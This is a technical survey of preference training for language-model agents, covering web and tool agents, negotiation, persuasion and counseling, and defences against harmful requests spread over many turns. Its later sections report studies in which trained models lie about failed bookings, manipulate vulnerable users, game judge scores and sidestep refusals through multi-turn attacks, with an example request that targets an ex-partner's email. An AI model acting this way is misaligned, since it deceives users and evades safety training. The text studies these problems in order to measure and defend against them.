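Small models often fail almost every agent task before they are trained on such tasks. In tests by Song and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0 on household tasks, so its runs would have contained no successes to use as preferred examples. Most methods for agents therefore begin with demonstrations by an expert, which may be a stronger model, a person or a hand-written program.

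### Expert successes and the agent's own failures

ETO, introduced above for its loss, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on expert runs, which include a written rationale before each action.
2. Let the model attempt every training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's run on the same task, and prefer the run with the higher reward. Drop the pair if the rewards are equal.
4. Train on the pairs, then use the result as the new model and the new reference policy for another round.

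These are average rewards out of 100 with Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024. Rejection sampling here means adding the model's own successful runs to the expert data.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

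Training on failures clearly helped, since adding only more successes made little difference. The largest gain was on unseen science tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water.

Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for the first two rounds and then fell. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and the next two left the agent scoring below the fine-tuned model. Song and colleagues blame the declines on overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert runs.

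ETO also depends on the demonstrations. When applied to the untrained model on WebShop, it lowered the reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection sampling raised the reward to 48.4, and applying ETO afterwards added 2.8 points.

### What else separates an expert's run from the agent's

A preference pair records which run is better but not why. An expert and a small model may differ in their decisions, but also in the length of their rationales, the phrases they use most or the way they write tool calls. DPO can use any of these differences to fit the pair.

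Suppose both runs have ten turns and the expert begins every rationale with a typical phrase. Training could raise the log-ratio of each expert turn by 0.5 and lower that of each agent turn by 0.5 through phrasing alone. At β = 0.1, this gives a margin of 1, which nearly halves the pair's gradient weight. The model then learns less from the actual mistake, although its decisions have not improved.

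Fine-tuning on the expert's runs first reduces the problem, because the agent picks up much of the expert's style. To check for remaining differences, one can train a small classifier to distinguish the expert's turns from the agent's when both chose the same action. Any difference it finds is unrelated to the choice of action, and DPO could learn it too.

Comparing single actions doesn't remove differences in style. Song and colleagues also tried pairs in which the agent follows the expert's run for several steps and then chooses the next action itself. The WebShop reward fell to 8.3. Using a learning rate ten times lower and a β of 0.5 raised it to 62.8, still slightly below supervised fine-tuning. They suspect the labels were inaccurate because each was based only on final rewards. Differences in style could also have contributed if the expert's actions were usually preferred.

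### Tree search on websites

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, had the agent generate both the preferred and the rejected example in each pair. They began with DPO on whole WebShop runs, using xLAM, an agent model based on Mixtral 8x7B. The success rate rose from 28.6% to 40.6%, although a figure caption in the paper gives 37.5% for the trained model. The trained agent still almost always chose from the first page of search results. An agent can't learn to look further from preferences between finished runs if it hardly ever does so in those runs.

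Agent Q therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search to find better actions:

1. On each page, the model proposes several actions and ranks them by how useful they seem.
2. The search tries one, favouring actions that have often led to success and actions it has rarely tried.
3. The model finishes the task from there, and the run scores 1 or 0.
4. The score updates the average of every action along the path.
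5. Two actions on the same page become a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. Each value combines the action's average score with the model's ranking.

The ordinary DPO loss then covers one action, including its written reasoning. Putta and colleagues give a theorem that this training finds the best policy if the probability of preferring an action is the sigmoid of the difference in Q-values. Agent Q's labels do not meet that condition, because once the gap between two actions' estimated values passes the threshold, the action with the higher value is always labelled as preferred, regardless of the size of the gap.

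The main test was on OpenTable, a live website for restaurant bookings, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole runs | 71.8% |
| Or pairs from tree search, without the model's ranking | 75.2% |
| Or full Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Full Agent Q, with search during use | 95.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced 48.6 of the 63.1 points gained without search during use. Training on pairs from the search tree scored 3.4 points higher than training on pairs of whole runs, and adding the model's ranking gained another 6.5. On WebShop, Agent Q beat whole-run DPO by only 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues attribute this small gap to WebShop's shorter tasks, which take 6.8 steps on average, compared with 13.9 for a booking. GPT-4V judged whether each booking had succeeded, so any consistent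 errors it made could also have shaped the training data.

Searching a live site also requires the agent to take real actions and be able to return to earlier pages. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes with emails, payments or official filings may be hard to undo.

### Preferences between page elements

Preference pairs for web agents can also come from recorded demonstrations, without new runs. *WEPO* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 real websites. At each step, it pairs the recorded action, which is preferred, with an action on each of three other elements of the page. It chooses elements close to the correct one in the page's tree structure, because neighbours often have similar functions. For example, if the user wants a 15-inch laptop, the filter for 13-inch laptops is a useful wrong answer.

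Llama-3-8B chose the right element and operation in 55.1% of steps after supervised fine-tuning, 61.1% after DPO with random wrong elements, and 63.5% after DPO with nearby wrong elements. With one nearby wrong element per step instead of three, accuracy was 57.7%. All actions have the same short format, so they can differ little in style.

The method treats only the recorded element as correct. If a page has two links to the same place, training penalizes one of them even though both work. The test also supplies the recorded history at every step, so it does not show whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes.

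A small ranking model first narrows each page to a list of candidate elements, and this step became the main limitation. With ten candidates, step success was between 46.5% and 55.0% on the three test sets. When Liu and colleagues made sure the list included the correct element, step success rose to between 85.4% and 88.7%.

### Step-by-step comparisons in simulated homes

A simulated home can return exactly to an earlier state, which makes branching easy. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, used this for IPR, the method that HPL later built on. (They are a different group from the one behind M-DPO.)

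The agent follows an expert run generated by GPT-4 up to some step and then acts by itself. To score the expert's action and the agent's action at that step, the fine-tuned model continues five times from each, and the score is the average final reward. If the expert's action scores higher by a set margin and the agent's finished run also earned a lower reward than the expert's, the rest of the expert run becomes the preferred half of a training pair and the rest of the agent's run becomes the rejected half. The total loss is the sum of a DPO loss on whole runs, a DPO loss on these partial runs and a supervised loss on the expert runs.

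These are the average rewards with Llama-2-7B:

| Training | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR's lead over ETO is less certain than it looks. The ETO scores on WebShop and ALFWorld were probably copied from Song and colleagues' earlier paper, since they are identical even though the two papers used different numbers of expert runs (1,624 and 1,938 for WebShop). The table also shows the best round for each method. On WebShop, IPR scored 63.6 after one round, 71.3 after four and 68.1 after five. In the later HPL experiments, which used a newer model, IPR and ETO were nearly equal.

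The supervised loss was the most important of the three parts. Without it, the InterCode-SQL score fell to 31.7, far below the model's score before preference training. The score fell only to 58.0 without the DPO loss on remainders, and to 59.3 without the DPO loss on whole runs. In the M-DPO experiments on mathematics, however, adding a supervised loss reduced the final scores. The difference probably arises because the mathematics models wrote their own preferred runs. An expert's text is less probable under the agent's policy, and DPO can make it even less probable while widening its margin over the rejected run.

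The five continuations made IPR take about three times as long to train as ETO. On WebShop, the resulting labels agreed with a hand-written scoring rule up to 82% of the time. Replacing the continuations with a trained reward model gave a score of 68.9, between ETO's 67.4 and IPR's 71.3.

### An expert that follows the agent

IPR compares actions only in states that the expert reached. In *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) instead collected an expert's actions in states that the agent reached. Their agent, EMMA, sees images of a simulated home. At each step, the expert, a language model, reads a text description of the same scene, generated from the simulator's data, and names the action it would take. DPO then trains EMMA to prefer this action to its own. If the two actions are identical, the pair has no effect.

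This is DAgger with a DPO loss, so it addresses covariate shift as well. The expert improves during training because a second copy of the language model reviews the agent's past runs and stores feedback for later attempts.

EMMA succeeded in 82% of 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. The best of the other vision-language models, InstructBLIP, reached 22%. EMMA is built from InstructBLIP, and training changed only the layer that connects the image features to the language model. The 60-point gap reflects the combined effect of the expert's advice, the use of the agent's own states and the DPO loss, so it does not measure the effect of DPO alone. A language model that acted on text descriptions reached 91%.

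*World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025) uses preference pairs to train a model both to choose actions and to predict the next state. A tree search in the simulator supplies the data for both tasks. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o on the paper's own benchmark, VoTa-Bench. Trajectory losses mask observations, but a separate prediction task may still teach the model how its environment behaves.

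### Keeping a coding agent's attempts varied

A coding agent can try to fix a bug several times and use tests to choose among the results. This works best if the attempts differ. EntroPO, the entropy-enhanced method mentioned earlier, is meant to preserve that variety. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different actions.

Suppose the objective includes a bonus of α times the policy's entropy. The algebra for a single decision then gives

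π_best(y|s) is proportional to π_ref(y|s)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(Q(s, y)/(α+β))

and the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( (α+β) · [log π(y_w|s) − log π(y_l|s)] − β · [log π_ref(y_w|s) − log π_ref(y_l|s)] )

With α = 0, this is ordinary DPO. For whole runs with repeatable observations, each log-probability becomes a sum over the agent's turns.

If two kinds of fix have the same Q-value and the reference policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the target policy of ordinary DPO keeps those shares. With α = β, they become 75% and 25%, and the chance that four attempts include the rarer fix rises from 34% to 68%. This helps when only one of the two fixes will pass the tests and the model can't predict which, provided the agent gets more than one attempt.

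### Learning from one-step mistakes in tool dialogues

DiaTool-DPO, the tool-use method described earlier, compares whole dialogues. Chen and Yuille compare single actions instead. Their method, Agentic-DPO, starts with a model fine-tuned on expert runs, which also becomes the reference policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. At a state from an expert run, sample four possible next actions from the current model without executing them.
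2. Discard any that a program cannot parse, and any that call the same tool with the same arguments as the expert.
3. Use the most probable remaining action as the rejected one and the expert's action as the preferred one.
4. Train with DPO plus a supervised loss on the expert's action, then sample new mistakes for the next round.

Chen and Yuille describe the log-probability of an action as the sum of a score for the decision and a score for how it is written. Training on a preference pair can therefore make the model favour certain tool names or notation. To prevent this, they rewrite every pair in one of four randomly chosen formats. Some change the notation, and some rename tools, for example from find_user_id_by_name_zip to lookup_customer_by_name_zip. The state and both actions always share a format. Preferences about wording should then average out over many updates, while the preference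 about the decision stays the same. Another variation adds an earlier failed tool call to the history and leaves the correct next action unchanged.

Agentic-DPO was tested with Qwen3.5 models on tool use (StableToolBench), customer service with a simulated shopper (τ-bench retail) and web navigation (Mind2Web). Each score is an average over three random seeds.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | τ-bench retail, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
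|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.1 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| The same, with varied formats | 83.4 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On StableToolBench, varying the formats produced most of the improvement, even without preference pairs. On τ-bench, varying the formats added only 2.1 points, and Agentic-DPO added another 17.6. ETO's results on τ-bench varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. GRPO, which learned from fresh conversations, reached 40.0 but took 8.5 times as long per training step as Agentic-DPO.

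When Chen and Yuille removed the varied formats from Agentic-DPO, its StableToolBench score fell only from 90.9 to 88.0, but its score on a version of the test with altered tool descriptions and prompts fell from 85.5 to 76.6. This is direct evidence that preference training can depend on surface features. It is less clear how much more robust Agentic-DPO is than supervised training with varied formats, because the paper reports the supervised model's score on the altered test as 81.1 in its main results but about 61 in two more detailed breakdowns.

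The supervised parts of the method are essential. Without the initial fine-tuning, the model scored 0 because its actions could not be parsed. Without the supervised loss during preference training, it scored 72.5, well below the 83.4 from supervised training with varied formats. Under Chen and Yuille's formula, the preference loss starts with less than 1% of the supervised loss's weight. Each round of preference training also continues the supervised training, which could explain part of the gain. Comparing the method with a supervised model trained for the same number of steps would show how much.

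Agentic-DPO never runs the rejected action, so if an assistant could look up either the order or the customer first, the method treats the expert's choice as right and the other as a mistake. It also trains only in states from expert runs, unlike EMMA.

### Shortened runs and a failed training run

Expert runs often contain wasted steps, such as a search that finds nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, removed such steps from 6,196 runs of agents that answer questions about images. GPT-5.4 first marked which rounds supplied a fact that a later round used. A program then made one of several edits:

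- Pruning removes rounds whose results no later round uses.
- Strict merging also combines rounds that depend on the same earlier rounds and feed the same later ones.
- Relaxed merging requires only the same earlier rounds.

For comparison, a language model deleted rounds that looked redundant, without a map of the dependencies.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking. Average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks was 48.4% after training on the original runs, 50.0% after training on pruned runs and 44.3% after training on runs shortened by the simpler deletion. Pruning's advantage may be partly luck, because they tested four checkpoints of the model trained on pruned runs and only one of the model trained on original runs. The other three checkpoints from pruned runs scored below 48.4%.

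They then used DPO with each shortened run as the preferred side and its original as the rejected side. Both runs reach the same answer. The loss covered whole runs, with β = 0.1 and a supervised loss on the preferred run. Starting from the model trained on original runs, five kinds of edit gave these results (in rephrased versions, a language model rewrote the merged reasoning):

| Preferred runs | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MMSearch | Tokens per question |
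|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 48.4% | 64.3% | 20,900 |
| Pruned | 47.2% | 54.4% | 4,800 |
| Strictly merged | 48.9% | 59.1% | 4,400 |
| Strictly merged, rephrased | 46.1% | 53.2% | 4,500 |
| Merged by the relaxed rule | 47.2% | 57.9% | 4,700 |
| Merged by the relaxed rule, rephrased | 47.0% | 60.2% | 4,000 |

DPO cut the number of tokens by more than three quarters, with little change in average accuracy. But accuracy fell in every case on MMSearch, which tests searching with text and images. This may be because the agent learns from the pairs that shorter runs are better, but not when to stop cutting. In a sample of the training data, pruned runs had about 18% fewer messages than the originals, while the model trained on those pairs sent 52% fewer. Some of this reduction may come from the model getting stuck in loops less often.

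The sixth training run, which used agent runs shortened by the simpler deletion as the preferred examples, diverged, and the agent overflowed its context window. Chen and colleagues say that these pairs pushed the model away from its usual distribution. Deletion had removed more text than the other edits, sometimes including facts that later rounds still relied on. A model already fine-tuned on the runs shortened by deletion did not collapse when trained on the same kind of pairs, and its average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The outcome therefore seems to depend as much on the starting model as on the pairs.

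The rejected run was longer than the preferred one in all six cases, as it was when segment-level training collapsed. But five of these six models trained normally with a supervised loss on the preferred runs. This suggests that longer rejected runs alone do not cause a collapse, although nobody repeated these experiments without the supervised loss.

### Choices that recur in the successes

| Method | Preferred side | Rejected side | What the loss covers |
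|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Usually the expert's run | Usually the agent's run | Whole run |
| Agent Q | Agent's better action | Agent's worse action | One action |
| WEPO | Recorded human action | Action on a nearby element | One action |
| IPR | Expert's remaining steps | Agent's remaining steps | Remainder and whole run |
| EMMA | Expert's advice | Agent's action | One action |
| DiaTool-DPO | Dialogue that asks or declines when it should | Dialogue that does not | Whole dialogue |
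| Agentic-DPO | Expert's action | Agent's likely mistake | One action |
| Shortened runs | Edited run | Original run | Whole run |

Nearly all the successful agents learned to produce valid actions through supervised training before they learned from preferences. WEPO needed supervised training less because its model only picks an operation and an element from a list. It makes sense to postpone preference training for a new agent until the model completes at least some tasks.

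Agent Q, IPR, EMMA and Agentic-DPO all compare actions from the same state and take the rejected side from the agent itself, so training targets mistakes the agent makes. The collapse of ETO's step-level pairs shows that pairing actions this way is not sufficient. IPR and Agentic-DPO also used a supervised loss on the expert's actions, and both did much worse without it. That loss is a sensible default when the preferred side comes from an expert, but is less clearly useful when both sides come from the agent.

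The best number of training rounds has to be tested for each agent. ETO peaked after one or two rounds and IPR after three or four. With Agentic-DPO, the 9-billion-parameter model needed only one round of training on new mistakes, while the 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds before it began to overfit.

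## Negotiation, persuasion and emotional support

Most of the agents above worked in environments that respond to the same action in the same way. In a negotiation, the observations come from another party, who has private aims and may react differently to the same words another time. Chance therefore affects every label, and success is usually clear only at the end.

A good turn can also look bad at first. A seller who opens high may annoy the buyer, but the opening price tends to pull up the final one. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), three language models bargained for a camera. Each paid $5 to $15 more on average when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520. A judge who saw only the opening and the buyer's complaint might have preferred the lower opening price.

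### Three kinds of score

Most studies of social dialogue use a judge model to rate the conversation. The trained model can then learn to say what the judge rates highly. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026), which trains a counselor model, the judge answers 22 questions about each session. One question is whether the counselor shared its feelings, so the model could raise its score by making up feelings.

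Scoring a negotiation by the agreed price leaves less room for a judge's taste, but the score must also assign a value to ending without a deal. If it rewards any deal, a model can score well by giving in. In *PrefBench* (2026), untrained models acting as sellers closed more than 99% of their deals, usually in the first round, but earned less than a simple rule that started with a high price and lowered it steadily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used a scheduling game to test a model trained on marketplace bargaining. The model agreed on a meeting in 92% of games, but in 63% the result was worth nothing to the person it represented. Averaging the price over completed deals has the opposite flaw, because a model can score well by holding out for a few excellent deals and losing the rest.

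Profit also misses some of what people want from a negotiation. Oh and colleagues asked 180 people to choose between pairs of negotiations. Profit predicted their choices with an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MERIT, a score that also counts how far the price moved and whether the buyer got the desired item, reached 0.80. MERIT's weights were fitted to such choices, which may favour it in this comparison.

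For persuasion, the score can be the change in a listener's stated attitude. *ToMAP* (2025) measures how much a simulated listener agrees with a claim before and after each of the persuader's turns, and rewards the difference. These differences add up to the total change over the conversation, but ToMAP trains each turn on its own difference, so an argument gets no credit for making a later one more persuasive. A listener may also agree out of politeness, or because the persuader lied.

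### Filtering conversations and crediting utterances

*SOTOPIA-π* uses the judge's score only to select training examples. GPT-4 generated 100 social tasks for each round, and two copies of a model played each task with ten pairs of characters. Supervised fine-tuning trained Mistral-7B first on GPT-4's high-scoring conversations and then on its own, with no rejected examples. In tests with GPT-3.5 as the partner, Mistral-7B's average goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.62, matching GPT-4's.

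On 14 hard scenarios, GPT-4 as judge rated the trained model almost as high as the GPT-4 agent (5.71 versus 5.89), but human raters put it further behind (4.29 versus 5.25). The gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings widened with training, so filtering alone can teach a model the judge's preferences.

A conversation's final score does not show how much each turn contributed to it. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1 after reading the finished conversation. Each utterance's reward was its rating multiplied by the final score. They calculated this separately for reaching the goal, building the relationship and gaining knowledge, then rescaled and averaged the results. They trained a reward model to predict this average from the conversation so far, and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, one turn at a time.

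These are goal scores on the hard scenarios, with a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's conversations as the partner:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the final goal score | 5.61 |
| GPT-4o rates utterances without seeing what follows | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o sees the whole conversation, goal only | 7.21 |
| GPT-4o sees the whole conversation, three aims | 7.81 |

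The whole gain disappeared when GPT-4o could not see the rest of the conversation, which is direct evidence that a turn's value becomes clear only later. GPT-4o's ratings could also help choose where to branch for DPO, but they could not replace the branches, because a rating of one utterance does not show how the partner would have responded to a different one.

The improvement held with five partner models and five judge models, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it does not come from exploiting the score. Agreement among the judge models is weak evidence for this if they share the same biases, and the study's human ratings show smaller gains. From SOTOPIA-π to Sotopia-RL, the goal score rose by 0.97 when rated by GPT-4o but by 0.48 when rated by people, from 5.41 to 5.89. Adding the two extra aims raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 and the human rating by only 0.09.

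### Preference pairs for emotional support

In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) built DPO pairs with a tree search like Agent Q's. GPT-4o-mini played both the distressed person and the supporter, starting from 100 existing dialogues. At each turn the search tried several support strategies, such as asking a question, and continued the conversation for a few steps. A judge model scored empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy. Each pair combined a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring alternative from the same turn.

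With Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score for choosing the right strategy (out of 100) rose from 29.8 before training to 31.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 34.5 after DPO. The model's bias towards favourite strategies rose from 1.18 before training to 2.65 after supervised fine-tuning, but was 1.11 after DPO, so DPO mainly avoided a bias that supervised training had introduced. When Zhao and colleagues picked the rejected strategies at random instead of by search, the score was 31.8 and the bias stayed at 2.65. With Qwen2.5-7B, strategies rejected at random worked almost as well as those found by search.

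Human raters found the DPO model's responses more acceptable than the supervised model's in 68% of comparisons and less acceptable in 20%. The strategy scores come from fixed test sets, so they do not measure how the model would handle a new partner who reacts to it.

*DecoupledESC* (2025) reports a less favourable result for DPO on preference pairs that combine a strategy with its wording. The trained models relied heavily on questions, and their bias in choosing strategies barely fell. A rejected reply may use the right strategy but word it badly, and DPO then penalizes both the strategy and the wording. The paper proposes training the two separately.

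Baruch and colleagues instead had the model being trained write its own candidate replies. They worked on motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. At every turn, Llama-2-7B wrote several replies to a patient who smokes or is obese, played by GPT-3.5. Each branch continued for up to five more messages before GPT-3.5 scored it, and the best and worst replies became a DPO pair. Over seven rounds, the average session score rose from 3.45 to 3.98. The best model trained without this lookahead reached 3.78, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

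GPT-3.5 again played both the patients and the judge in the final test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do with other patients. The starting model also had no instruction tuning, so some of the gain may come from learning basic conversation.

### Persuading people and bargaining over prices

The most direct test of preference training for persuasion used real people, but with single texts instead of dialogues. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured the attitudes of 835 Americans before and after they read personalized texts on ten political issues. Each training pair came from earlier human data and had two arguments for the same claim, of which the preferred one had shifted readers' agreement by at least three points more than the other.

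Supervised training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage, which had trained the model on conspiracy texts. Adding IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected replies, changed it by 0.03. With about 167 people in each condition, the true gain could be as large as about 0.2. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose the IPO settings by whether a judge model found the output coherent, so they may have picked settings that hardly changed the model. The study therefore shows that this particular training added little, but other preference training might still make a model more persuasive.

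*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to choose a strategy at each turn for persuading a resident to leave a burning area. The tests included both simulated conversations and live ones with people. The system achieved more evacuations than a language model without such training.

Some of the segment-level DPO results above concern bargaining. Several newer studies of price bargaining use other training methods but include informative tests against new partners. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter buyer model on human-preferred negotiations with GPT and Gemini sellers. Against DeepSeek-v3.2, a seller absent from the training data, the buyer's MERIT score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when several products were on offer, but only from 1.325 to 1.332 with one product.

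In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer faced a seller instructed to beg for a quick deal. The buyer exceeded its budget in 0.2% of games, compared with 7.8% before training, and took 70% of the available surplus in the deals it made. This counts as robustness by the study's measure, but a company might not want its assistant to press a desperate seller that hard.

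### Longer messages and easy concessions

Ma and colleagues found that every preference method they tried made the agent's output longer. They argue that good social strategies need more words. When they stopped segment-level DPO's conversations after ten turns to equalize length, it still outperformed the other multi-turn methods. The emotional-support pairs may also push a model toward longer output, since the preferred utterances were 27% longer on average than the rejected ones.

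An agent that concedes too easily can go unnoticed in self-chat. After supervised fine-tuning on expert conversations, the score of Ma and colleagues' agent rose from 7.24 to 7.81 when it talked to itself, but fell from 7.70 to 7.53 when it talked to GPT-4o. They say the agent had become "persuadable".

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) measured this problem directly in motivational interviewing. When a client argues against changing, a counselor can fail by dropping the subject or by lecturing. They took 452 such moments from real transcripts and built DPO datasets that differed only in which failure served as the rejected reply. A judge model then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 142 held-out moments. The first number below is how often the judge found the trained model's reply better at keeping the goal in view, and the second is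 how often it found the reply more respectful of the client. For both, 50% means no change.

| Model | Goal, after rejecting lectures | Respect, after rejecting lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

All three models became less persistent, but only two became clearly more respectful. For example, when a client said that five or six beers were spread over a whole evening, the original Qwen3 model replied that this could still be binge drinking, while the trained one called it "a good point". Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 strengthened this trade-off, to 26% for the goal and 73% for respect. Using the opposite failure, dropping the subject, as the rejected response changed little because the models rarely did this before training.

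A simple instruction in the prompt did better, at 45% and 81%. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to preference optimization, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies lowered the goal rate even further, to 35%, so the problem is not specific to DPO. Three trained coders agreed poorly about persistence, but their majority verdict matched the judge's in 76% of decided comparisons.

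*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes preference pairs in which the preferred reply, at each of three turns, resists a false appeal or accepts a valid one. Including both kinds matters because a model trained only to resist could also reject valid appeals.

### Deception and manipulation

Ma and colleagues note that goal and relationship scores rose together, and infer that their agents did not succeed through threats or deception. However, they did not count false statements, and a lie that the partner never discovers may not lower the relationship score.

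SOTOPIA-π includes a safety test with nine conversations per model, in which one character wants to injure someone. The final model expressed an intention to injure in 44% of them, and the base model in all of them. The model trained only on GPT-4's conversations also did so in all of them, and it used about twice as many toxic words as the base model.

Oh and colleagues report that buyers do better in markets that allow deception, with deal rates 10.6 percentage points higher. Their results by market suggest that much of this difference comes from comparing markets with several products to markets with one. Among single-product markets, the average deal rate was 78.4% without deception and 78.6% with it, and MERIT was only 0.07 higher with deception.

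In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that training can produce manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using repeated rounds of KTO, a method related to DPO that does not need paired responses. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

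When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, the model learned to recognize them from their background and manipulate them, while behaving normally with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Using judge models to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The conversations had only one or two turns. The researchers also wrote the vulnerability into the users, so the experiment doesn't show how often feedback from real users would teach a model this behavior.

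### Checking a gain measured with a simulated partner

As with any user simulator, the first check is to test the model with a partner from outside the training data. Segment-level DPO raised the goal score by 0.75 in self-chat but by only 0.35 with GPT-4o-mini, which was not a training partner. At least one new partner should be stubborn, impatient or ready to walk away.

Negotiation evaluations should score a failed deal at its actual value to the person the agent represents, and report the deal rate and average price alongside that score. For counseling or support, scoring warmth and progress separately can show when one improves at the expense of the other, which a single average would hide.

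Human raters should compare the old and new models without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 55% could still be due to chance. Ideally, some raters should also talk to the models, because people who only read transcripts don't feel the pressure of a sales pitch.

Lies are unusually easy to count in simulated negotiations because the developer knows each side's private facts. A checker can compare every claim about costs, budgets or rival offers with those facts, before and after training. Vulnerable users need a separate test because a random sample may include few or none of them. If they make up 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will include two of them on average, and none 13% of the time.

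## Preference data against harmful requests spread over many turns

In the manipulation studies above, the model misled its users. A user can also mislead the model by spreading a harmful request over turns that each look harmless. Suppose someone asks how password resets work, then what support staff check before resetting an account, and finally how to pass those checks for an ex-partner's email. Many people have good reasons to ask the first two questions, and only the third reveals the aim.

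### Why training on single requests falls short

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse single harmful requests. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well this carries over to conversations. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B gave harmful help in 78.0% of their multi-turn attacks, a share called the attack success rate. Circuit breaking, which alters a model's internal representations of harmful content, lowered this rate to 28.0% with single-turn data and to 16.5% with multi-turn data.

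Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the gap mathematically in *TRACE*. (They are a different group from those behind ToRL and the DAgger study.) As with covariate shift, a preference loss does not constrain the model in conversations outside the training data. Small risks also add up, so a 5% chance of a harmful reply at each turn becomes about a 40% chance of at least one over ten turns.

They also prove a bound for training on single requests:

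risk ≤ [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the sum of the original model's probabilities of harmful tokens over an attacker's conversations with the trained model. A fraction ρ of B comes from conversations that match a training example with the same harmful aim. Training divides the probability of harmful tokens in those examples by at least e^Δ. ε limits how much this probability can differ between an example and the matching conversation, and L is any increase in risk elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound is 31% of B. Even perfect suppression in the matching conversations would leave 20%, because that share of B has no matching training example. The bound does not prove that training makes a model safer, since B is not the original model's risk in its own conversations.

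The TRACE method trains on single requests but gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was still 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for previous methods. Single-turn data can therefore help more against multi-turn attacks than results with ordinary losses suggest.

### Making a defensive pair

A defensive pair starts with the dialogue up to the turn where the user's harmful aim becomes recognizable. In the example, the preferred reply declines to help with the ex-partner's account and explains how the user can recover their own. The rejected reply explains how to pass the checks. Both replies follow the same dialogue history, so the ordinary turn-level loss applies.

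The data also need long harmless dialogues. If every long conversation about account security ends in a refusal, the model can fit the pairs by refusing whenever a conversation is long or mentions passwords. A useful counterexample keeps the first two questions but ends with a user locked out of their own account, with the helpful answer preferred over a refusal.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind SDPO) used reinforcement learning to train a model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless dialogues, matching the harmless ones to the harmful ones in length and style. Raising the share of harmful dialogues made the model more robust to attacks written by people, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests and give worse answers. Using a larger share of harmless dialogues instead reduced wrong refusals only slightly.

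### When refusal becomes right

Let p be the share of people reaching a given turn who have the harmful aim, h the harm that a full answer would do in their hands, and c the cost of refusing someone honest. Refusing is better than answering when

p · h > (1 − p) · c
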